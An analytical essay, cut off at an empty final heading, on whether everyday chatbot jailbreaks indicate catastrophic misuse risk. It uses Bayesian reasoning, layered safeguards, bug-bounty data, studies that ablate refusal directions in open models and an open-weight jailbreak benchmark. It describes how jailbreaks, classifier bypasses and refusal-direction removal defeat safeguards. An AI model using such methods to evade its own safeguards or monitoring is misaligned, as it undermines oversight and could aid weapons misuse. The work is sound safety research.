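# Everyday jailbreaks as indicators of catastrophic misuse risk

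## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the question of prediction

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards and obtains output its developer wants it to refuse. Many jailbreaks do no real damage. In January 2024 a customer of the British parcel firm DPD, unable to get help with a missing parcel, asked the firm's chatbot for a poem criticising the company and then asked it to swear. The chatbot did both, and the exchange went viral (University of Sydney, 2026). DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched the AI off (Reuters report in BusinessLIVE, 2024). If someone asked the same underlying model for help with growing a dangerous pathogen, how much should the swearing change our estimate of the probability that the request would succeed?

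The question has an exact form. Write T for the event that someone has talked a system into trivial misbehaviour, and G for the event that a request for help with a pathogen succeeds on that system, for an attacker of some given skill and patience. An observer who has not heard of T holds some probability P(G). After hearing of it, the observer should hold P(G | T), and Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other:

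$$\frac{P(G\mid T)}{P(\neg G\mid T)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}\times\frac{P(T\mid G)}{P(T\mid \neg G)}$$

How much a trivial jailbreak should change the observer's estimate depends on the last fraction. It compares how often such jailbreaks turn up on weak systems, which would also give way on the pathogen, with how often they turn up on strong systems, which would hold. To take invented figures, suppose the observer starts with a 10 per cent probability that a system is weak. If people find trivial jailbreaks on 95 of every 100 weak systems and 90 of every 100 strong ones, finding one raises that probability only to about 10.5 per cent. If they find them on 50 of every 100 weak systems and 5 of every 100 strong ones, it rises to about 53 per cent.

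A leading indicator is a quantity observable now that should change our estimate of how likely a later, worse event is. Whether trivial jailbreaks are a leading indicator of catastrophic misuse therefore depends on how the failures of different safeguards are correlated.

### The safeguards

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that learns its behaviour from examples. Developers use further training to make the model refuse some requests, because they cannot simply write a list of forbidden sentences into it. Scott Alexander described the method on the blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Testers ask the model problematic questions, and the training procedure rewards acceptable answers and penalises the others. Penalising one kind of insult also makes related insults rarer, because the network generalises. But it generalises imperfectly,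 and users keep finding prompts that the training does not cover.

A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests, outputs or the model's internal signals and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that guard one of the company's models, Claude Fable 5, against use in cyberattacks. They are smaller AI systems that run during the conversation, and when one blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably benign. This safety margin annoys legitimate users, but it means that a prompt can get slightly past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. The biology classifier has a similar margin, blocking clearly harmful content, dual-use content (material with both peaceful and hostile applications) and some additional content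 that is very likely harmless.

The two requests in the opening example may therefore be subject to different safeguards. A request for profanity may only have to get past refusal training, while a request about a pathogen may also have to get past a classifier and later monitoring of the account. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Some jailbreaks are not deliberately blocked at all. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says it does not intend to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt. This prompt is the set of standing instructions placed before a user's message, and Anthropic publishes it.

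Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work on. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each group of testers sets its own threshold for "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "universal" more loosely, for a technique that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, shows why universality matters in practice. The kinds of harmful project his team worries about require many exchanges with the model, so an attacker needs a method that yields accurate answers repeatedly,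 and a single toxic reply would not help.

The domains that matter most here are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, along with serious cyberattacks, because misuse in these fields could kill many people or cripple vital systems. Timm and colleagues test the same domains.

### Existence, frequency and harm

Reports that somebody has "jailbroken" a model can refer to whether a jailbreak exists, how often attempts succeed, or how much harm a success allows. People constantly confuse these three in public arguments about jailbreaks.

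The existence of a jailbreak is the easiest fact to establish and the least informative about catastrophic misuse risk. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial testing that tries to measure something from testing that serves as an "existence proof", which needs only one example of bad behaviour. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and CNAS treats all models as vulnerable in principle. If that is right, jailbreaks exist for weak and strong systems alike, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is close to one and an observer learns almost nothing from finding that one exists.

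For frequency, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak obtains a harmful answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, computes it as

$$ASR = \frac{N_{\text{violating,attack}}}{N_{\text{evaluated,attack}}}$$

where the numerator counts the responses under attack that break the rules and the denominator counts all the responses that the testers evaluated. The benchmark pairs this figure with a baseline, the share of violating responses when testers put the same requests plainly. Without the baseline, a model that answers everything anyway would make any jailbreak look powerful.

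The formula is simple, but what it measures depends heavily on the testing procedure, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also argues. One reason is that testers can allow different numbers of retries. If a request succeeds with probability p on a single attempt, the probability of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case where p is 0.01 and K is 392, which gives about 98 per cent. For the same model and the same request, a tester who counts single attempts could thus correctly report 1 per cent, and a tester who counts the best of 392 could correctly report 98 per cent. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying without losing their account.

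The measured success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published set of supposedly harmful prompts that includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has arguably broken no rule, but the answer still counts as a successful jailbreak.

Then there is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

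$$E(ASR) = TPR\cdot\alpha + FPR\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Errors in judging whether a jailbreak succeeded make it harder to compare trivial and grave requests, because they distort the results most in well-defended domains, where accuracy matters most. Suppose a judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures. If a jailbreak truly obtains profanity 80 per cent of the time, the measured rate will be about 73 per cent, which is tolerable. If the same jailbreak truly obtains help with a pathogen 1 per cent of the time, the measured rate will be nearly 6 per cent, and most of that will be false positives.

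The harm from each successful jailbreak is a separate question. An answer can break the model's rules and still be useless, because it is wrong or because any search engine would have supplied it. The harm depends on uplift, which is what the model's output lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) notes that a growing body of research treats getting past safeguards and extracting useful output as distinct objectives. Researchers use the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of usefulness that a jailbreak causes, defined as the relative drop in performance of the jailbroken model compared with one without safeguards.

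The expected harm from some type of request is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average harm of a success. Even if DPD's chatbot had sworn for every customer who asked, the expected harm would have been close to zero. When the request is for help with a pathogen, the average harm of a success is so large that even a very low success rate deserves attention.

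### Two opposed answers

One answer to the question of prediction is that a developer who cannot stop trivial misbehaviour cannot be trusted to stop the worst kind. Alexander made the classic case for this in the same 2022 essay. OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into racist remarks. It put a great deal of effort and its best available technique into the problem, and users got round the result anyway. On this view, the method failed, which is significant even if profanity and offensive jokes do not matter in themselves. The people who used the method told Alexander that they had no better one ready for more dangerous systems.

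Alexander also expected OpenAI to fix most of the embarrassing cases eventually, by collecting examples and training the model against them. But learning from failures doesn't work when a single failure would be disastrous, so a fall in trivial jailbreaks would not show that the grave ones had gone. His main worry was control over future AI systems in general, of which misuse by malicious people is only a part, but the same reasoning applies to misuse.

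Others have made the same case since. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists jailbreaks among the early signs that the technology is very hard to control. It argues that developers can only patch local problems by trial and error, with little insight into their causes. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) compares such repairs to patching holes in a dam that is about to burst.

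A more mechanical version holds that a successful jailbreak switches off refusal on every subject. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests the security of AI systems, told the BBC, "Once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic" (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). If that were generally true, a jailbreak that produced profanity would be nearly as informative as one that produced the pathogen advice.

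The opposing view is that trivial failures are weak evidence of catastrophic risk because developers put their effort where the harm is. Davies argues that robustness has improved mainly through targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training, and much less because models have become more capable. Companies make that investment for a narrow subset of requests, so a new model can look very robust in its developer's documentation even though people post its toxic outputs online within days. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when a well-known jailbreaker announced success against Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that its strongest protections are in classifiers separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals does not disable them.

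Consistent with this picture, Timm and colleagues argue that because developers have spent the most effort on bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity, a system that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too. Their argument doesn't support inferring weakness in those grave domains from weakness in ordinary ones, and on the second answer that inference is a mistake.

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Redwood Research, January 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argues that a company might manage catastrophic misuse even if its models stayed easy to jailbreak. He assumes that serious help with a biological weapon takes many queries. Suppose it takes 100, and monitoring has only a 5 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance of at least one catch is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent, and a single catch is enough to ban the user and call in the FBI. This figure assumes that the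 catches are independent, and Greenblatt grants that the scheme fails against someone who can get past the monitors as consistently as past the model. If ten queries were enough, the chance of a catch would fall to about 40 per cent. The company also has to build the monitoring, which Greenblatt did not take for granted.

Much of the disagreement is about what the developer was trying to prevent, and with which defence. Alexander's example is persuasive because OpenAI had tried hard to prevent the outputs in question, whereas a leaked system prompt is not evidence of a failed defence, because Anthropic never tried to prevent the leak. More commonly, a developer has made some effort against profanity and far more against pathogens. In that case the second answer seems more plausible, provided that the additional defences really do fail separately. They might not, even if they run as separate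 programs, since one technique might defeat both.

### Near misses

Other industries have long had to decide what they can infer about catastrophic failures from harmless ones. A near miss is an event that could have ended in a serious accident but did not, through luck or because a defence held. A precursor is an event that completed part of the path to an accident and would have become one if further defences had failed. Nuclear regulators estimate the probability that the rest of the path would have followed. To misuse a model for help with a pathogen, someone might have to get past its refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring, obtain an accurate answer, and be able to act on it. Getting a chatbot to swear completes at most the first of these steps, and only if the training that failed to prevent the swearing is the same barrier that a request about the pathogen would have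 faced.

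## When a bypass carries over to more dangerous requests

A jailbreak that gets insults out of Claude Fable 5 may also get help with a pathogen, depending on which defences the two requests share. Anthropic describes four kinds of cyber safeguards for Fable 5: access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse after the fact.

### Two requests through one system

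| Defence | Request for insults | Request for help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Any account will do | Ordinary accounts get a weaker model |
| Refusal training | Applies | Applies |
| Domain classifiers | Find nothing to block | Block the exchange |
| Offline monitoring | Little reason to act | Can lead to limits on the account |

In biology, extra layers of protection can make a bypass less useful. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology query, because its own assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier to let through more everyday health and educational questions. This cut the number of blocked queries by about 85 per cent in its tests, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.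 Someone who talks the system out of refusing such a request may therefore get an answer from the weaker model. Professional biologists will need vetting to get fuller access, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company has enrolled the first participant in an access programme.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar defences for its Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version of the model that refuses a broader range of requests.

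Refusal training is the only layer that clearly applies to both requests, and even it may be stronger for some kinds of request than for others. OpenAI put additional work into Astra's refusals of cyber requests. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who gets Astra to swear has not necessarily tested any of that work.

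The layers also differ in what happens after a failed attempt. People can try to make a chatbot swear as often as they like, because nobody loses an account for failing. Greenblatt's scheme for Redwood Research would not allow unlimited attempts on a biology model. He would set looser limits for cybercrime, where keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below about 100,000. A few hundred queries about a biological weapon could be too many. The acceptable failure rate can therefore differ greatly between two grave domains, even when both have the same layers.

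### How well the separate layer holds

The most detailed public evidence on domain classifiers comes from Anthropic's researchers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote many example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The answer classifier scores each answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it midway.

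To test an early version, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Even within this one domain, the number of successful reports varied widely, from four on the most resistant question to over 30 on the easiest. The early version was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44 per cent of normal traffic.

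A follow-up experiment measured how much each layer contributed. The researchers ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against systems with different defences. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16 per cent of them. That figure is low, probably because the testers had altered the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced it only to about 14 per cent. A classifier on the requests brought it down to 2 per cent, and adding one on the answers brought it to 0.5 per cent. Refusal training, the layer that applies to both the insults and the pathogen, therefore stopped about an eighth of the prompts that would otherwise have succeeded, and the classifiers stopped about 96 per cent of the rest.

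Sharma and colleagues then built a system for chemical weapons that needed less compute, and tested it with 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training. The success rate was 86 per cent against refusal training alone and fell below 5 per cent with the classifiers. This version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In the earlier human test, none of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a general bypass of refusals doesn't automatically carry over.

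The classifiers are not necessarily secure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of a system of the older design uncovered four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question, at half the detail of an unguarded model. Separate layers can also fail for mundane reasons. During the original bounty programme, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

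The newer design judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. It also adds a probe, a very small classifier that works from the numbers inside the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on the same jailbreak attempts and found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier also worked better than combining two external ones. Layers help only to the extent that they fail on different attempts, so this difference between classifiers matters more than the number of layers.

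### The safety margin and three classes of jailbreak

Getting past a grave-domain classifier is not always dangerous, because these classifiers also block less dangerous requests as a safety margin. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw); low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find; and benign use, such as debugging. Anthropic intends its classifiers to block everything in the first two groups. They also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, and these make up the safety margin.

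Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far past this boundary they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous territory, but not the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. At the end of June 2026, it considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor, including the one that had led the US government to restrict the model.

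A bypass that works on only some requests limits an attacker because serious projects have many steps. The most successful tester in Sharma and colleagues' study got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step project would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. This somewhat overstates the protection, because the attacker would still have partial answers for the other steps.

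A minor jailbreak is better evidence about more dangerous requests than profanity is, because it has at least got past the relevant classifier. How much better depends on the size of the margin, meaning the harmless material that the classifier also blocks. If a developer widens the margin, users will run into it more often and report more bypasses, even though the system has become safer. If the developer narrows it, as Anthropic did for biology in August, less of the blocked material is harmless, so a reported bypass of the same classifier should worry us more.

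The scheme has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that requests can be ranked from benign to harmful and that each technique works only up to some point in that ranking. A technique that kept the classifier from detecting anything would work across the whole range, but if its discoverer happened to demonstrate it on something harmless, the report would look minor until somebody tried a worse request. Second, the developer decides where each jailbreak falls in the ranking and has an obvious interest in the answer.

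### Is refusal one mechanism or several?

The argument so far has treated refusal training as a single layer that applies to both requests. Peter Garraghan's claim that a working jailbreak gives access to every topic depends on the stronger assumption that the model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse requests for insults and requests about pathogens. Researchers can investigate this directly in models with public weights.

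As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a line from the average point for requests the model answers to the average point for requests it refuses gives a direction in that space. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single such direction controlled refusal of harmful requests. Removing it from the activations made the model stop refusing them, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too.

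In a later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime and requests too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, with a typical cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more of everything, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar change of wording when users ask a model to disclose its system prompt.

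Removing directions is the more relevant test because it resembles what a jailbreak does. Joad and colleagues removed directions from three models and counted how many refusals of harmful prompts turned into answers. Depending on the model, removing the direction learnt from hate speech reversed between 0.4 and 19 per cent of refusals, and removing the one learnt from requests for help with crime reversed between 14 and 48 per cent. Removing a direction learnt from a mixture of all eleven categories reversed between 70 and 87 per cent. The categories do seem to share a common core, but an intervention aimed at one subject often misses it. The paper also reports that removing a general safety direction made safety refusals collapse on several datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single categories.

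Models appear to recognise harm through a similar mixture of general and category-specific signals. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, computed a general harm direction and subtracted it from the direction for each of eleven risk categories. They then added the remainder to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The remainder often changed the answer to yes for hate speech and adult content but had little or no effect for malware, so the models may recognise malware as harmful mostly through the general signal. If so, a jailbreak that suppressed this signal for a request for an offensive joke could also help with a request for malware. This is conjecture, because Park and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

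Recognising harm is also partly separate from refusing. In one of Park and colleagues' models, the hate-speech remainder increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1 per cent of the time. *HARC* (2026) proposes that some jailbreaks exploit this separation by suppressing refusal while leaving the signal for harm intact. This would help explain why a probe can catch what refusal training misses, even though both depend on the same network.

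The clearest evidence that harmful requests on different subjects rely on shared mechanisms concerns what happens after refusal has failed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that a jailbroken model needs to write harmful answers. Setting about 0.001 per cent of all parameters to zero, or even half that, sharply reduced such answers. Zeroing parameters identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The parameters that produce harmful text therefore overlap heavily across subjects, but this doesn't show that the refusal mechanism is also shared.

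The results also do not hold equally for every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal for harm, while in Llama it depends on broader moral content. The main causal test covered only OLMo-3, with 42 pairs of requests. All these studies used open models, and most edited the models' internals, which an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot cannot do. The categories I have described did not include biological weapons, where a developer may have trained refusals most intensively.

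 The evidence favours a partly shared refusal mechanism, so a bypass of refusals on one subject should count for something on another.

### Putting numbers on the inference

G again means that a grave domain is breakable, and T means that someone has discovered a trivial jailbreak. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of G by the likelihood ratio, P(T | G) / P(T | ¬G). A prior of 10 per cent, for example, is odds of 1 to 9.

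Suppose first that refusal training is the only defence for both requests. If it is weak enough for the pathogen request to succeed, a trivial jailbreak will almost certainly turn up, say with probability 0.95. If it is strong, trivial jailbreaks will be rare, say 0.20. Then

$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.95}{0.20}\approx 0.53$$

which is a probability of about 35 per cent. Now give the grave domain a separate classifier. Trivial jailbreaks are then common whether or not that classifier holds, so the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, the figures that raised the estimate only to about 10.5 per cent in the earlier example. The same news more than triples the estimate in one case and hardly moves it in the other. One forum author's experience fits the separate case: a technique that drew other harmful answers from Claude Opus 4 got no response from it about anthrax, probably because of a classifier.

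An outsider often doesn't know whether the defences are shared or separate. If the two cases seem equally likely beforehand, the correct figure after finding a trivial jailbreak is 16 per cent. This is below the midpoint of 10.5 and 35 per cent because trivial jailbreaks are much more common where the defences are separate. Finding one therefore lowers the probability of a shared defence from 50 per cent to about 23 per cent.

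### Existence and effort

The figure of 0.20 for a strong shared defence is hard to justify once a system has millions of users. Suppose each attempt at a trivial jailbreak succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000 on a weak system and 1 in 100,000 on a strong one. Because the defence is shared, this hundredfold difference is directly relevant to the pathogen request. But if an observer learns only that at least one attempt has succeeded, how much this reveals about the system's strength depends on how many people have tried.

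| Attempts | Chance of a success, weak system | Chance of a success, strong system | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 64 | 88% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 10% |

After a million attempts, a screenshot of a swearing chatbot tells the observer nothing about which system produced it.

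The number of attempts before the first success says much more. If that success came on attempt n, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p_w(1-p_w)^{n-1}}{p_s(1-p_s)^{n-1}}$$

where p_w and p_s are the success rates on the weak and strong systems. A success on the first attempt gives a ratio of 100, and one on the thousandth gives about 37. Beyond roughly 4,650 attempts the ratio drops below one. A jailbreak that took 10,000 attempts favours the strong system by about 200 to 1, so hearing about it should make the observer less worried than before. These sums assume independent attempts of equal skill. Real attackers learn from their failures, and hardly anyone outside the company knows how many there were.

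Bounty programmes record attackers' effort. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in sufficient detail. They found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on their older system, or 0.019 per thousand, and one in about 198,000 attempts on their final system, or 0.005 per thousand. The improvement is uncertain because, with only one event, the 95 per cent interval for the final system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older system's rate.

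Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks of the older system. One for an intermediate design took 100 hours. The final system's single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. For Fable 5, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours produced two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one.

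These figures describe only the people who took part. Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside their bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for another intermediate design, which no participant had done, though the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent. An attacker who gets past every layer this way may be getting advice from a much less competent model.

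### Arguing from grave to trivial

The discussion above is about inferring a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Researchers can also reason in the other direction, from a failure in the best-defended domain to probable weakness in others. FAR.AI's researchers do this when they treat weakness on bioweapons as a sign of weakness elsewhere.

In the worked example, the downward inference, P(T | G), is 95 per cent whether the defence is shared or separate. The upward inference, P(G | T), is only 35 per cent if the defence is shared and 10.5 per cent if it is separate. The downward inference is stronger because, if the insults have to pass only some of the layers that guard the pathogen advice, a technique that defeats all the layers should also defeat those few.

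However, a high probability after the news about the pathogen doesn't mean the news was informative. With the separate defence, trivial jailbreaks already had a probability of 90.5 per cent, so the news adds less than five points. With the shared defence, it raises the probability from 27.5 to 95 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each probability rises by the same factor as in the corresponding upward inference, which ends lower because it starts from a much lower prior.

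The downward inference can also fail when the layers are not nested. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud and scams, and the company says separate classifiers block some of the subjects they leave out. A technique that exploits a blind spot in the biology classifier might therefore be blocked by a different classifier when used for fraud. The inference is safest for subjects such as profanity, which have no special classifier, but an observer could have guessed the answer for those subjects without it.

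## Tests across harm categories on open-weight models

The calculations so far have used invented figures for how often trivial and grave failures occur together. Testing the same models on requests from many harm categories can supply some real ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* is a good first source because it tests only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Without the classifiers and account monitoring that commercial services add, these models have little protection besides refusal training, which handles requests for insults and requests about pathogens alike.

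### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons tested eight models, chosen mainly by how often people downloaded them. Three are small (from Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba) and five are large (from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and OpenAI). The testers took 264 requests from an existing MLCommons collection, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. They gave each model every request in its plain form, then again rewritten with twelve known jailbreaks. They left one jailbreak out of the analysis because the automated judge could not assess it properly. Every attempt was a single prompt.

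The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap:

$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR is the share of answers that do not break the rules, so a 10-point gap means the jailbreaks added ten unsafe answers per hundred.

| Hazard | Unsafe answers, plain request (%) | Unsafe answers, under attack (%) | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
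| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
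| Overall | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

When the testers asked plainly, requests for sexual content drew unsafe answers thirteen times as often as requests about violent crimes. When they used jailbreaks, the rates of unsafe answers for all eleven hazards were within eight points of each other, and requests about indiscriminate weapons drew unsafe answers as often as requests for sexual content.

A single defence shared across all subjects would produce roughly this pattern, because a jailbreak that disables it also removes any extra caution the model had about weapons. If weapons had a separate defence, the rate for weapons requests should have stayed well below the others. MLCommons gives a similar explanation: the attacks disguise a request so that the model no longer recognises it, and refusals can fall furthest for the hazards that models normally refuse most often.

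But the rates converge more than the simplest version of this explanation predicts. If a jailbreak switches off refusal in a share q of attempts and changes nothing else, a hazard with an unsafe rate of b without the jailbreak should have a rate of q + (1 − q)b under attack. With q at 8.5 per cent, this formula reproduces the overall rise but predicts rates of about 10 per cent for violent crimes, 12 for weapons and 27 for sexual content. The measured rates were 17, 18 and 18 per cent.

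Something must therefore have reduced the number of unsafe answers on sexual content. Some models may have refused any prompt that looked like a jailbreak, whatever its subject, or failed to understand the rewritten requests. MLCommons gives both as possible reasons why three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. A model that reacts to the form of a prompt would treat weapons and sexual content alike, so this would also be a defence shared across categories, but a different one from the defence that makes models refuse plain requests.

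The choice of requests may also have contributed. MLCommons started from about 12,000 prompts and kept those that at least two of twelve screening models had answered unsafely. Within each hazard, it then favoured the prompts that most of the models had handled safely. This selects requests of similar difficulty in every category, which real users would not do.

The table provides limited evidence about weapons for two reasons. First, each plain rate rests on only 192 answers, so the figure for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers and the figure for weapons seven. Second, for most hazards, an answer counts as unsafe if it gives specific, usable help or if it merely treats the harmful act as acceptable. The published rates combine the two, so 17.85 per cent does not measure how often the models gave useful help with a weapon.

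### What judge error does to the comparison

MLCommons calibrated its automated judge on 859 answers that people had labelled. The judge wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe answers and missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones. With these figures, the earlier formula for the measured success rate becomes

$$E(ASR) = 0.836\,\alpha + 0.379\,(1-\alpha) = 0.379 + 0.457\,\alpha$$

where α is the true rate. A true difference of ten points between two hazards would appear as one of about 4.6 points, so such a judge would make all the hazards look more alike than they are.

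The formula also shows that these error rates cannot apply to the benchmark's own results. A judge that flagged 37.9 per cent of safe answers would report at least that rate for every hazard, even if every answer were safe, but the highest rate in the table is 22.66 per cent. The calibration answers came from only 15 requests and a different set of models, and may have included more borderline cases. People outside MLCommons therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the table.

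Under attack, the judge cannot have flagged more than about 15 per cent of the safe answers on child sexual exploitation, or the measured rate in the table would be higher. Errors below that limit could still greatly change the comparison between hazards. Suppose the judge caught 83.6 per cent of unsafe answers in every hazard and never flagged a safe one. The true rates under attack would be about 18 per cent for child sexual exploitation, 21 per cent for weapons and 27 per cent for intellectual property. If it also flagged 12 per cent of safe answers, the true rates would be about 4, 8 and 15 per cent. The highest rate would then be almost four times the lowest, compared with one and a half times in the published table.

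Judge error could explain why the range narrowed only if the judge did worse on answers to jailbreaks than on answers to plain requests. It very probably did, since it flagged at most about 1.6 per cent of safe answers to plain requests about violent crimes, and MLCommons reports that answers to jailbreaks are harder for both people and programs to assess. Some of the rise for weapons is therefore probably false alarms, though the published data do not show how much.

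Low rates of harmful answers are especially sensitive to errors in judging. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models, ten of them open-weight, on 400 requests put plainly and again inside published jailbreaks. The judge marked the best models' answers as harmful for 1.8 per cent of plain requests. If it wrongly flagged about that share of safe answers, all of these apparent failures would be false positives. A person rechecked about 80 answers per model and agreed least with the judge on the models that jailbreaks broke most often.

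Changing the judge affects models' absolute success rates much more than their rankings. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, scored answers from 79 models in two ways. A simple search for refusal phrases gave an average success rate of 51 per cent, while a language model acting as judge gave 22 per cent. Yet the two methods ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is encouraging for studies of whether models that are weak in one category are also weak in another, although a judge that misclassifies one model's answers because of their style could still make that model look weak in every category.

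### Why averages are not enough

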